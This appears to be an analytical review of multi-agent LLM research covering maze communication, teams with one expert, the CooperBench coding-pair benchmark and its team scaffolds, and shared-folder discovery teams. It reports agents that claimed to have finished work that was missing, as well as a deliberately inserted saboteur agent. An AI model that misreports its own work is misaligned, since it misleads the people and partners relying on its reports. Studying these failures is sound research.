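This works only if the stated probabilities are reliable. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini did no better with probabilities than with moves alone, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 100 solved mazes to correct each stated probability, taking the partner's previous message into account. After four rounds of messages, the correction at least doubled the success rate of every model.

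Some of that gain had little to do with communication. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal probabilities for down and right helped GPT-5.4-nano about as much as the trained correction. The trained correction helped GPT-5 slightly more than the rule did.

When agents sent each other the full text of their responses, success fell close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes alone with the full map. Two features of Shi and colleagues' setup may explain why long messages didn't help here, while o3's long opening did. Agents saw only their partner's latest message, so a map shared earlier was lost unless someone repeated it, and the prompt told them to hurry. A long message probably helps only if it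 contains the map in a usable form and the partner can still read it when choosing a move.

### Teams in which one agent knows the answer

Neither agent in a split maze has enough information to find the route alone. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which one agent already has the relevant knowledge and the team only has to use it.

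Their teams have four agents. Each agent first answers alone, then tells the others its answer. The team holds four rounds of discussion, with a new random speaking order in each. Every agent then gives a final answer separately, and the majority answer becomes the team's.

In two of the tasks, which come from psychology experiments with human groups, the agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In a third, they rank four candidates in a student election. One agent receives the expert information. The error is the sum of each item's distance from its correct position, so an item in third place that belongs in first adds 2. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

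| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Election | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Pappu and colleagues split the team's shortfall into two parts. The identification gap is the improvement from naming the expert, and the leveraging gap is the shortfall that remains afterwards. On the Moon task, naming the expert brought no improvement, and the teams' error was still about 10.6 points higher than that of the expert alone. On the election task, naming the expert nearly halved the shortfall. Pappu and colleagues cite psychology research reporting that human groups match their expert once they know who it is.

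The instructions named the expert and told agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, change it only for specific reasons and avoid averaging. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did not cause the loss, though this check used only three runs per team type. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models from 2024. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

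Stronger wording did help. Pappu and colleagues used an automated search to improve the prompt for the Moon task, and the resulting prompt told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, against 13.6 for the expert alone, which removed two-thirds of the team's shortfall against the expert. Discussion was making the answer worse on this task, so their objection that such a prompt eliminates the value of discussion matters little here.

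### Larger models on harder questions

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The expert could change from question to question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
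|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall short of their experts by 6.3 to 41.1%. That range compares teams that did not know who the expert was with the last column. In their conclusion, they apply this range to teams that did know, but those teams fell short by 3.7 to 24.2%. Teams that knew who the expert was also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

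The last column is a demanding standard because it counts every question that any member answered correctly before the discussion, even by a lucky guess. The researchers also used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, picking a model that had answered correctly if there was one. No team in ordinary use would have that help, which makes the result on Humanity's Last Exam more striking. Teams learned which member to trust and still scored 11.5 points below the figure in the last column.

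### Meeting in the middle

To find out why teams lost the expert's knowledge, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label conversations in which everyone knew who the expert was, about 30 for each ranking task. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise.

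Teams that made more of these compromises had larger shortfalls, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the election task. Teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert, and worse when the expert gave way. None of these correlations was statistically significant on the yacht task. Compromise may be partly a symptom of initial disagreement, since agents that start far from the expert's ranking have more to argue about and more to get wrong.

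Larger teams lost more. In teams of two, four and eight, the correlation between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, and naming the expert did not remove the effect. Simple averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose the expert places an item correctly, every other agent misplaces it by d positions in the same direction, and a team of n agents settles on the average. The team's error is then

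d × (n − 1) / n

or 0.5d for two agents, 0.75d for four and 0.875d for eight.

Averaging also limits the damage a bad member can do. If one agent in a team of n misplaces an item by D positions and the others are right, the item's average position moves by only D/n. Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the worst possible ranking and telling it to make the team do badly. The error barely rose on the Moon and yacht tasks.

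They suggest that the same search for consensus weakens both experts and saboteurs. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only three runs. The majority vote also offers some protection whether or not agents compromise, since one saboteur has only one vote in four. They did not test a saboteur that the team believed to be the expert, which is the case where a prompt telling agents to copy the expert would be most dangerous.

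### Speaking order, voting and authority

In the maze, weak pairs often fail to share what they know, so a good opening to the conversation recovers much of the lost performance. In teams with one expert, every agent states its answer before the discussion begins, but the team gives the expert's answer too little weight. Telling the team who the expert is only partly corrects this. A researcher who sees a low team score should check whether the necessary information ever appeared in the conversation. If it did, improving how the agents share it is unlikely to help much.

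Neither group tested all the obvious changes to the procedure. Davidson and colleagues varied who spoke first, but Pappu and colleagues shuffled the order every round, so we can't tell from their results whether an expert should speak first or last. An expert that speaks first might set the terms of the discussion, as o3 did in the maze, while one that speaks last would have the final chance to correct the others before they vote.

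Pappu and colleagues found that discussion followed by a vote beat a vote without discussion on all five benchmarks, even when no agent knew which one was the expert. They also tried a structured debate and a version in which agents could decline to speak, but both scored below the share of questions that at least one member had answered correctly. Every version ended in a majority vote with equal weights, so none gave the expert's vote more weight or let the expert decide after hearing the others.

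Davidson and colleagues didn't test authority either, because both agents always had to agree on a move. Shi and colleagues let the last speaker decide but didn't compare that rule with any other.

Pappu and colleagues could test the effect of giving the expert the final decision by scoring the expert's answers in their existing runs, because every agent already submits its own final answer. If the expert's answer is as good after the discussion as before, the team is losing the expert's knowledge in the vote, and a different decision rule would recover it without any change to the models. If the answer is worse, the other agents have talked the expert out of a better one, and giving the expert the final decision would not be enough.

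## CooperBench: two coding agents with a message channel, then with a team scaffold

In the maze, the agents only had to agree on a route. Agents that share a programming job must also write code that fits together, and they can fail at this even when their conversation goes well. CooperBench tests pairs of coding agents on such jobs. In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues published its first results, from agents that had little more than a message channel between them. By June, their project had rerun the tasks with several team scaffolds, so the results show how much the score depends on the set-up.

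### Two features in the same code

Each of the 652 tasks starts from a real open-source program, such as the image library Pillow, and asks for two new features, one from each agent. Khatua and colleagues wrote features that tend to affect the same code, and checked that each group of features was compatible by writing a joint solution that passed all the tests. In 77% of the tasks, the two features' separate reference solutions conflict.

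The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, so that the main difficulty is coordination rather than coding. Each agent works in its own copy of the code and cannot open its partner's. The agents run in OpenHands with the added messaging tool, and each can take up to 100 actions. Raising that limit did not improve results. When both agents finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo baseline, one agent writes both features.

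The table shows success rates calculated from the published counts, and the share of solo successes that each model lost when it worked as a pair.

| Model | One agent (%) | Two agents (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 28.1 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 13.3 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 4.6 | 27 |

Khatua and colleagues call this loss the "curse of coordination".

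In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, success would fall somewhat even without coordination problems, because every feature has to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent score (√0.686, or about 83%), three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual scores are lower, so adding agents probably did some further harm.

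Khatua and colleagues add a comparison with people in the COLM 2026 version of the study. Pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved 3 out of 10, so splitting the work doesn't make the tasks impossible. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of its scaffold, because people don't need a program to show them messages or keep their memory.

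They also looked at tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone. Even the best models failed about half of these tasks when working as a pair. For the two-agent example at the start, this suggests that two finished halves fit together about half the time. The true figure may be higher, because an agent that wrote a feature once might fail the next time. If each agent repeats its success 90% of the time, both finish in 81% of cases, and the chance that their finished halves fit together is 0.5 / 0.81, or 62%.

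### Messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, with no clear benefit to the final score. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time both with and without the messaging tool. Across the five models, the average success rate was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

The merging procedure hides some of the benefit of messaging, at least for two models. It first tries standard merging software. If the result fails, it keeps both agents' versions of any conflicting lines, and if that fails too, it uses a small model that Khatua and colleagues trained to resolve trivial conflicts. With standard merging alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3% to 16.7%. The later steps turned more failures into successes among the pairs that worked without messages, which erased the advantage.

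Agents had fewer conflicts when they planned early. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs whose first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Messages in successful runs also contained more line numbers and file names.

Two agents could agree on where to edit and still fail. In one task, they had to extend a function that groups items in a list. One was to add an option to treat capital and small letters as different, which had to be off by default. The other was to add an option to reverse the order. Their ten messages totalled more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. The second agent decided to add both options itself to avoid a conflict, and reported that the first option was on by default. Its partner didn't notice the mistake, and the pair failed.

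Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or claimed to have finished work that was missing.
- In 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent ignored a direct question.

With only 50 runs, the order of these causes is uncertain. Given the margins of error, the most common cause could account for about 29 to 56% of the runs and the least common for 16 to 40%. The three categories add up to 100% and all concern coordination, so we can't tell from them how often an ordinary coding error was to blame. In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues combine the first two causes and add another, which is trouble using version control tools (software that programmers use to track and combine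 changes).

### What the prompt asked the agents to do

Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains. They started with a basic prompt, studied how agents failed, and added an instruction for each kind of failure. Many agents had treated coordination as optional, so the researchers explained in the new prompt that a program would merge the agents' work. Others had sent vague messages, so the new prompt required exact file names and line numbers. It also required a final status message and banned placeholder comments for a partner's code, because those comments caused conflicts.

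Khatua and colleagues report that several of these additions greatly reduced the errors they targeted, but give no success rates for the earlier prompts, so the size of the overall gain is unknown.

The final prompt focuses on merge conflicts. It tells agents to share their approach and to divide each file by line number, but it doesn't tell them to agree on default values, function names or behaviour. The two agents that extended the grouping function mostly followed these instructions, so the prompt may be partly why the models neglected what the code should do. Evaluators could easily test this by adding an instruction to state what each new option does and its default value.

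According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the researchers believe that better prompting won't solve the problem and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. But the January results don't rule out that better prompts would help, because the main experiment used only one prompt.

### Adding a lead, a task list and a shared folder

The January study left other scaffolds to future work. In May 2026, CooperBench's own team reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results link to agent transcripts in the project's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That account also hosts the benchmark's dataset, and its recent contributors include "arpandeepk", presumably Arpandeep Khatua.

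The team scaffold makes one agent the lead and the other a member. A shared task list shows who is doing what, and only one agent can claim each task. Each agent still writes its own feature in a separate copy of the code. The member then saves its changes in a shared folder called the scratchpad. The lead adds those changes to its own copy, resolves any conflicts, runs the tests again and submits the result.

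This integration step takes about as long as the earlier work. In a typical task, the member finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds and the lead after 4 minutes 23 seconds. The scaffold also had a protocol for formal requests and replies between the agents. In practice, the lead spent part of its time asking the member to mark tasks as done.

Early trials show how easily a fault in the set-up can look like poor teamwork. The project member ProKil (2026), in *docs*, describes several attempts at a single task:

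- In a team using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the member saved its work in the shared folder and the lead never integrated it. Neither agent put anything in the file that the scoring program reads, so both features failed. After an update that included a clearer prompt, both passed.
- Codex agents downloaded each other's changes but never merged them. ProKil put the requirement to merge in a heading and listed the exact commands. Both agents then merged, and the result passed 33 of 34 tests.
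- In another run, both Codex agents submitted the same complete solution. The scoring program rejected it because the second copy had nothing left to change. With that fault corrected, both features passed.

These are single runs on one task, so they can't show how often such problems occur. But a plain instruction sometimes changed whether the agents integrated their work, which weakens the claim that prompting can't help.

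### Results on the full benchmark

The table shows the results of the May rerun. Some runs produced no score, so the table also gives success rates that count those runs as failures. A shared repository in Git, the standard version control program, let the agents download and merge each other's code.

| Set-up | Successes / scored runs | Success rate (%) | Rate if missing runs fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
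| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 329/645 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| One agent | 362/652 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| Team scaffold | 390/636 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| Team scaffold without the request protocol | 403/651 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

With the team scaffold, the coordination gap is negative, since the team beats the lone agent by about 5.8 points. A standard test of whether this could be chance is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

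where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the success rate of all the runs together. If the set-ups were equally good, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. Here it is about 2.1. If the 16 missing team runs count as failures, the lead shrinks to 4.3 points and z to about 1.6, so the result depends on what happened in those runs.

The lead is more secure without the request protocol, at about 6.3 points (z ≈ 2.3) regardless of how the missing run is counted. But that version had already come first in a trial on 50 tasks, and a set-up chosen for its high score tends to have benefited from luck.

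Because every set-up attempted the same tasks, a paired test would be better. It ignores the tasks on which both set-ups succeeded or both failed. If b is the number that only the team solved and c the number that only the lone agent solved, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

With missing runs counted as failures, b − c is 28 for the full team scaffold. This would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if the team and the lone agent had different outcomes on no more than 204 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 319, but they probably tend to solve the same easy tasks, which would lower that number. The project has published data for each set-up, so anyone can try this comparison without new runs.

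Both tests treat the 652 tasks as independent, but the tasks are built from only 199 features, so each feature appears in six or seven tasks on average. An agent that struggles with one feature may fail every task that includes it, which makes the results less certain than they appear from z.

The team may also have used more computation, but Codex recorded no token counts for these runs. The lead's extra phase gives the team another chance to test and repair its code, and a scaffold could give a lone agent a similar second pass. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two agents would do better than one with the same amount of computation.

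CooperBench attributes the Git pairs' failures mainly to integration. In 56% of tasks the agents' changes conflicted, and the scoring program then tested only the first agent's code, which the paper says lacked the second feature. In another 32% the agents submitted identical code, which the paper says happened because both had kept one feature and lost the other. These explanations can't apply to every such task, because 51% of the pairs succeeded although only 13% of merges were clean. Many pairs must have put both features in one or both agents' code.

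### Which parts of the scaffold mattered

CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* removes one part of the scaffold at a time and runs each version once on 50 tasks, again with GPT-5.5 in Codex.

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents with messages only | 13 |
| Team without the scratchpad | 15 |
| Team without the task list | 20 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 28 |
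| Team without a tool for waiting for messages | 30 |
| Team without automatic updates of the task list | 30 |
| Full team scaffold | 31 |
| Team without the request protocol | 35 |

Two set-ups have to differ by about ten tasks before the difference is unlikely to be chance. By that standard, the scratchpad and the task list clearly helped. The automatic updates could not have made a difference, because they don't work in Codex. Removing the request protocol raised the score by four tasks here (8 percentage points), but by only 0.6 points on the full benchmark.

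The scratchpad result may be due to these teams having no shared Git repository. The scratchpad was the intended route for the member's code to reach the lead, and without it the lead had much less to integrate. None of the ablation runs combined the scratchpad with Git, so they can't show whether the scratchpad helps beyond passing code along.

Switching to GPT-5.5 did not by itself solve the January problem. With messages only, pairs solved 13 tasks (26%), compared with 24 for one agent. GPT-5 pairs had a similar success rate, 28%, on the full benchmark. The comparison between models is rough because the May scoring was stricter. ProKil had removed the step that kept both versions of conflicting lines, because it usually produced broken code. Even so, access to the partner's code seems to have helped more than the change of model.

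The results also depend on the scaffold that runs each agent. In a follow-up, CooperBench (2026) compared Codex with mini-SWE-agent, a simpler open-source program, on the same 50 tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, the team solved 29 tasks and one agent solved 28, so the team's advantage shrank to one task. A later version of the team with a shared Git repository also solved 29. Pairs with Git solved 20 of 48 scored tasks, a rate well below the lone agent's.

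Repeated runs varied enough to change some of the rankings. In the ablation results for Codex, Git pairs solved 28 tasks and a single agent solved 24. In the project's other set of results for 50 tasks, the single agent solved 27 and the Git pairs solved 25. With the same team code, mini-SWE-agent solved 29 tasks in one run and 25 in another.

In one test, the project switched off the request protocol in mini-SWE-agent, and success fell from 58% to 54%, a difference of two tasks. The model's instructions in that program had never mentioned the protocol, so the switch changed nothing the model could read. A difference of this size can therefore arise by chance, and the project's other small gains need the same caution.

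The project kept one small change to the scaffold. The scaffold had been repeating the task list before every step in mini-SWE-agent, so each agent accumulated about 17 nearly identical copies. After the project changed it to show the list only when something was different, the team solved 30 tasks in one run and 28 in the next. The average rose from 27 to 29. Removing the repetition is sensible, but these runs are weak evidence that it helped.

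In a team with a lead, merge conflicts can also result from good coordination. In the January runs, agents that planned early had fewer conflicts. In the May team runs, 81% of teams that declared early who owned which part had a conflict, compared with 71% of the rest. One reason may be that a good lead copies the member's changes into its own code. When the scoring program tries to merge the two agents' work, it finds the same changes twice and reports a conflict. It then tests the lead's code alone, which can still pass. An evaluator who counted conflicts as coordination failures would therefore penalise leads for including the member's work.

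### Working in turn, with checks to protect earlier work

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), released in June, tested agents that work one after the other. The first agent writes its feature, and the second starts from a copy of the finished code. All runs used GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent. On ten tasks, a single agent solved three, the sequential team solved five, and the May team scaffold solved six.

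The advantage vanished on 14 tasks chosen because their features shared the most code, with the sequential team and the lone agent each solving five. In the most common failure specific to teamwork, the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own.

The project then required each agent to leave a check, a short program that tests whether its feature works. The next agent had to run the check and keep it passing. The scaffold removed the checks before final scoring.

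| Tasks | Sequential team | Sequential team with checks |
|---|---|---|
| First set of overlapping features | 5/14 | 8/14 |
| Second set of overlapping features | 9/14 | 8/14 |
| Original mixed set | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| All three sets | 19/38 | 20/38 |

All three gains in the first set came from tasks where the second agent had previously broken the first feature. The project expected the checks to fix this failure, so the pattern supports that explanation better than the change in score alone would. But three gains and no losses could easily be luck, since three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

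The project also designed the checks after studying failures on the first set, then tested them on the same set. The second set contained no failures of this kind, so the checks could only add work there. A better test would use new tasks, find those where a sequential team breaks earlier work, and rerun all of them several times with and without the checks.

Agents working in parallel did worse on the first set. When a planner divided the job between them, they solved two of 14 tasks, or three when an extra agent used checks to repair the merged code. Across 28 tasks, the parallel teams lost seven features that a lone agent had completed, while the sequential teams lost none.

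The project also tried a scaffold that runs agents in parallel, then has them work in turn if their code conflicts. The scaffold had to switch to turns in all 30 tasks tested, including ten whose reference solutions are compatible. Agents often edit shared lines that the shortest solution would leave unchanged, such as the list of libraries a program loads. Features that people can write separately may therefore still conflict when agents write them.

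### How a 60% result became 40%

The project tested several other changes on its ten original tasks, of which the baseline solved five. With both a limit on their budget and a safeguard for their use of Git, the agents solved six. On 20 tasks, they solved eight with this combination, while the baseline solved ten. Adding a reviewing agent that looked for unfinished features also led to six of the ten tasks being solved, but the result on 20 tasks was the same as the baseline.

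Such reversals are likely when researchers try many variants on few tasks. Suppose a variant has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks. It will solve six or more 38% of the time. The main comparison included seven variants. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 60% by luck is

1 − (1 − 0.377)⁷ ≈ 0.96

The real probability is lower, because all the variants ran on the same tasks, some of which are easy or hard for every variant. But a 60% score for the best of seven variants is still poor evidence of an improvement.

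CooperBench noticed the noise and dropped both changes. It concluded that the underlying agent's ability was limiting the team to about 50%, because four kinds of scaffold change had failed to help. Ten tasks are too few to support that conclusion. If a change raised the team's true success rate from 50% to 60%, the team would still solve five or fewer of the ten tasks 37% of the time, so the project could easily have discarded a useful change.

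### Whether team scaffolds hide a weakness

Khatua and colleagues objected to structured teamwork before the project built its own team scaffold. Citing high failure rates in earlier frameworks, they argued that "externally imposed protocols mask rather than solve the underlying coordination problem". The May results give this some support, because GPT-5.5 pairs with only messages did much worse than a lone agent. The team scaffold also reduces how much coordination the task requires, since the lead ends up with both features in its own copy and can repair them much as a lone programmer would. Working in turn reduces it further, because the second agent can read finished code instead of predicting what its partner will write.

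The usual reply is that people deploy agents with this kind of help. ProKil modelled the team scaffold on tools that Claude Code already provides for teams of agents. Human programmers also use shared repositories and task lists, and often put someone in charge of combining the work. Evaluators who want to know what a team of agents could produce should therefore include such tools.

The reply is convincing for that purpose, but it doesn't support a claim about the models' own ability to organise a team. Agents from different companies might have to cooperate without a common folder or an agreed lead, and a high score with the team scaffold is little evidence of how well they would do so. The human pairs' success shows that people can solve most of the tasks under the January constraints, so the agents' low scores there are still informative.

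The word "mask" also fits some parts of the scaffold better than others. A shared repository lets agents see each other's code, but they still have to decide what to read and how to combine it. Assigning a lead makes one of those decisions for them. On the full benchmark, Git pairs without a lead or task list came within 4.5 points of a lone agent, and the full team scored 10 points higher than the pairs. Some of those 10 points probably come from the assigned roles and the task list, though the two set-ups also shared code in different ways. To separate the effects, the project could give both groups the same folder and repository, assign a lead in one, and let the agents in the other decide who will integrate the code.

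## Agents that share findings through a common folder

In CooperBench, each agent wrote half of a program, and a message channel alone did not raise the pairs' score. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) instead gave every agent the whole task. In their main experiments, they counted the best result any agent reached. The agents ran in GitHub Copilot CLI, an ordinary scaffold for a single coding agent, with no assigned roles or leader. Agents in a team also had a shared directory and a prompt explaining how to use it.

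### What the agents write and read

At the start, each agent claims a numbered folder and records its approach there. It then reads the other agents' approaches and must change its own if an agent with a lower number has chosen the same one. The agents log the score of every attempt and add to one file of findings and another of failed ideas. A further file starts empty, for any rules they work out about sharing resources.

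Each agent keeps its own conversation, so it has to open the shared files to learn what the others have found. It is prompted to check them before it changes anything the team shares, and again after three attempts without an improvement. It may adopt a teammate's approach if a measured and reproduced result clearly beats its own, if it is stuck, or if time is nearly up. Even then, it should keep its work somewhat different from the teammate's, so that the agents don't all try the same ideas. The scaffold does not enforce these rules about copying.

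The three main tasks all return a score while the agents work, so an agent can check whether a teammate's idea is an improvement.

### The limit on separate attempts

Park and colleagues compare teams of k communicating agents (team@k) with the best of k separate ones (best@k). If each separate agent succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

best@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is close to zero, this is roughly k × p. With p = 0.001, five agents succeed 0.5% of the time and 33 agents about 3%. If p is zero, adding agents does not help.

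Suppose a task has three steps and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has to find all three, so p is 0.001. In a team of five that shares each step as soon as someone finds it, the chance that at least one agent finds a given step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The team completes all three steps with probability 0.41³, or 6.9%. It would take about 71 agents working separately to match that.

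With m steps, each found with probability q, the two formulas are

best@k = 1 − (1 − qᵐ)ᵏ

team@k = [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]ᵐ

Sharing gives no advantage when m is 1, because there is no partial discovery to pass on. The advantage also depends on the agents still searching in different ways. If the five agents copy one another so closely that they act like two, the team's chance falls to 0.19³, or 0.7%, barely better than the chance for five separate agents.

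Park and colleagues make the same argument with time instead of probability. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, while another needs five hours for the first and one for the second. Each takes six hours alone, but they finish in two if they share their findings. The model assumes that using another agent's discovery takes no time, and Park and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not a description of real agents.

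### Games with several levels

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games whose rules the player has to discover. Each game has six to ten levels, and what a player learns on one level helps with the next. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark, so any gain from communication is easier to see with a weaker model.

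Every agent plays its own copy of the game, with a limit on moves at each level. A teammate's solution therefore helps only if the agent repeats the moves itself. A game counts as solved if any agent clears every level. The table shows the average percentage of games solved, based on 64 runs per game for a single agent and 20 for each team size.

| Agents (k) | Separate, best@k | Communicating, team@k | Separate agents needed to match the team |
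|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 33 |

Park and colleagues summarise this by saying that a team of communicating agents matches four times as many separate ones. The measured ratio was 4.3 for three agents and 6.6 for five, which they take as a sign that the benefit grows with team size.

That ratio is much less certain than the finding that teams did better. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and two games, LP85 and FT09, account for about 87% of their lead over best@5. On LP85, teams succeeded in 65% of runs, while none of the 64 single agents did. On FT09, teams succeeded in every run, compared with 40% for the best of five separate agents.

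The published rates imply that single agents solved each of the other two games once in 64 runs. The estimate that it takes 33 separate agents to match a team of five depends largely on those two successes. If single agents had solved each game twice, the estimate would be about 21.

The team members used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of separate agents. The extra tokens don't explain the teams' better results, because matching those results with separate agents would have taken 3.8 times the tokens of a three-agent team and 4.9 times those of a five-agent team. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves never finished SB26, which teams of five solved in 15% of runs.

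The scaffold also helped teams in a way that a folder alone would not, by stopping an agent that got too far ahead from making moves until its teammates caught up. The agents could use the pause to exchange notes, so a warning was less likely to arrive too late, as could happen in CooperBench.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

The other two main tasks have no known best answer. In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the pieces fill across 70 hidden cases. In the compression task, agents build a program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy, and the smallest file wins.

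| Task and time limit | Model | Best separate agent | Best team | Separate runs / team runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 | 0.945 (three agents) | 60 / 20 |
| Packing, 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 (four agents) | 12 / 2 |
| Packing, 72 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 | 0.910 (four agents) | 12 / 2 |
| Classifier, 96 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes (four agents) | 4 / 1 |

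The previous best packing score, 0.894, came from a system with a similar design. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave four Opus 4.6 agents web search and shared folders for attempts, notes and reusable tools.

These are the best runs, so they show what a team can reach but not what it usually reaches. The Sonnet teams' best score was lower with 72 hours than with three, probably because there were only two long runs and 20 short ones. The separate agents had at least as many agent-runs in every row, so the teams did not win by having more attempts. But the classifier result comes from a single team, and another team might have done worse.

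The logs from the best packing run show the agents building on each other's partial discoveries. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely improved. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first one's message and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third also counted contact with the walls, and later refinements raised the team's score to 0.945. The best of the agents working separately also tried the contact rule but did not get as far in three hours.

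In the compression task, one agent's design had fallen behind at 1,993 bytes. The agent combined it with a teammate's smaller scoring layer to reach 1,959 bytes, and the teammate then saved two more by reordering some values. Agents working separately could not have combined their work like this. The smallest human-designed version is 2,461 bytes, but Park and colleagues produced that file themselves by compressing an existing open-source model, so people may never have tried to make the file as small as possible for this task.

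### Advice that a lone agent could also use

Besides instructions for sharing, the prompt for teams includes instructions to test every change, keep working while time remains, and switch to a fundamentally different approach after three attempts without progress. Park and colleagues added this prompt to the teams' task instructions and describe no equivalent for separate agents. Some of the teams' advantage may therefore come from ordinary single-agent elicitation, of the kind that helped Fulcrum's agents. Giving a lone agent the same advice without the folder would show how much of the advantage comes from the advice.

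*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers told all their agents to keep working until the time limit, usually 12 hours. The teams' prompt differed only in a note about a shared forum, where agents could post results and read one another's. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, a team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of 12 tasks. In a task to speed up a graphics-chip program, teams of ten scored 13.1 on average, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 11.8. Communication seems to help even without the extra advice, though team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents.

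Long conversation histories may also have held back the separate agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that agents made smaller changes as their conversations grew. They took agents that had stopped improving on a programming contest problem and either let them continue or cleared everything except the best solution. A single agent improved by 1.6% when it continued and 4.5% after a fresh start. A team of four improved by 1.4% and 9.2% respectively. A fresh start may therefore help a lone agent that has stopped improving more than teammates would, although the team gained most from one.

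### When separate agents did better

Teams need time before the benefits of sharing make up for the effort of coordinating. In ARC-AGI-3, separate agents led until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. In the compression task, the team trailed for roughly the first hour. Park and colleagues tested five agents that had to share the moves normally allowed to one. The team did worse than a single agent on both games tested, even though the researchers had chosen those games because communication helped there.

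On Terminal-Bench 2.0's command-line tasks, where the official check runs only after the agents finish, pairs of Sonnet 4.6 agents sharing one workspace solved 60.7% of the tasks. Single agents solved 52.5%, or 62.4% when the better of two separate attempts was counted. Park and colleagues suggest that without reliable feedback, agents cannot tell which of their partner's discoveries are worth adopting.

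The last two figures differ by only one or two tasks out of 89, so the difference may be chance. The comparison also favours separate attempts, because the official check picks the successful one. A user without such a check would have to choose between the two attempts blindly and would succeed about 52.5% of the time, so the pair would be the better choice for that user.

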